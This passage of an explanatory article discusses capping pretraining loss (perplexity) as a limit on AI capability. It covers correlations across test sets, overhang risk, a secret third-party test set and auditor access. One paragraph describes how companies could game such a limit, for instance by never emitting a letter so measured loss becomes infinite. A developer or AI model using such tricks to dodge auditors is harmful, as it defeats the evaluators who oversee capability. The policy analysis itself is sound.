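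Ivanov doesn't know how likely that is. His data come from a period when pretraining wasn't limited and companies could choose between improving it and improving the methods applied afterward. If pretraining were capped, they would put more money and talent into those later methods, so models might improve faster at a fixed loss than they did in his data. However, part of the measured gain may come from optimizing for benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* page mentions some evidence that makers of open models do this more aggressively, which would raise their scores more than their wider abilities.

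Ivanov's results also bear on Ord's worry about code. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, using only material from after the models' training ended. Losses on the three collections correlated strongly, so among these models a low loss on code usually went with a low loss on other text. The main result hardly changed with the choice of collection. Correlations between individual datasets were sometimes weaker, and none of the datasets covers images or sound.

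Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project support limits on perplexity, though they expect these to be incomplete. They think further training may be able to turn existing pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems despite the cap. They therefore propose adding other limits over time, and they think a flawed standard could develop into a better one if companies follow it.

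Larsen and colleagues worry more about an overhang, meaning progress that builds up unused. Under a cap, researchers could keep discovering better pretraining methods without applying them to the largest models. If the cap ended, or a company broke it, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the cap. Others could also steal the methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to restrict research on pretraining methods too. They still think the extra time helps, unless the harm from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the delay.

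Companies could also cheat. A model that never outputs the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, and since −ln 0 is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still satisfy any limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones, such as training data that raises the measured loss in ways that are hard to undo. Companies may also have honest reasons for changes that raise the loss. If a company starts training its models to predict several tokens at once, it may be unclear whether a worse loss on single tokens counts as gaming the rule.

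### What a shared test set would fix

Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for all the leading companies. Ivanov's study suggests this is technically feasible, since he compared models from different developers on the same recent text and corrected for differences in how they split it into tokens. If an OpenAI and an Anthropic pretrained model both had a loss of 0.76 on such a dataset, they would predict that text equally well.

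The third party would have to keep the text secret or replace it often, because a model that had trained on it would get a misleadingly low loss. The third party would also need access to the pretrained models, which companies don't normally release. The Rupture Brief notes that neither OpenAI's proposal nor the later essay by its leaders names an outside verifier, whereas Kaplan's reply raises the possibility of evaluators embedded in the companies.

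Even if losses were comparable, they would describe only the first stage of training. Two companies could both stop at a loss of 0.76, and one could then spend ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning in cybersecurity. Only one of the models might then be Critical in OpenAI's sense. To find out, evaluators would have to test the finished models against protected systems, and they would need different tests for biology.
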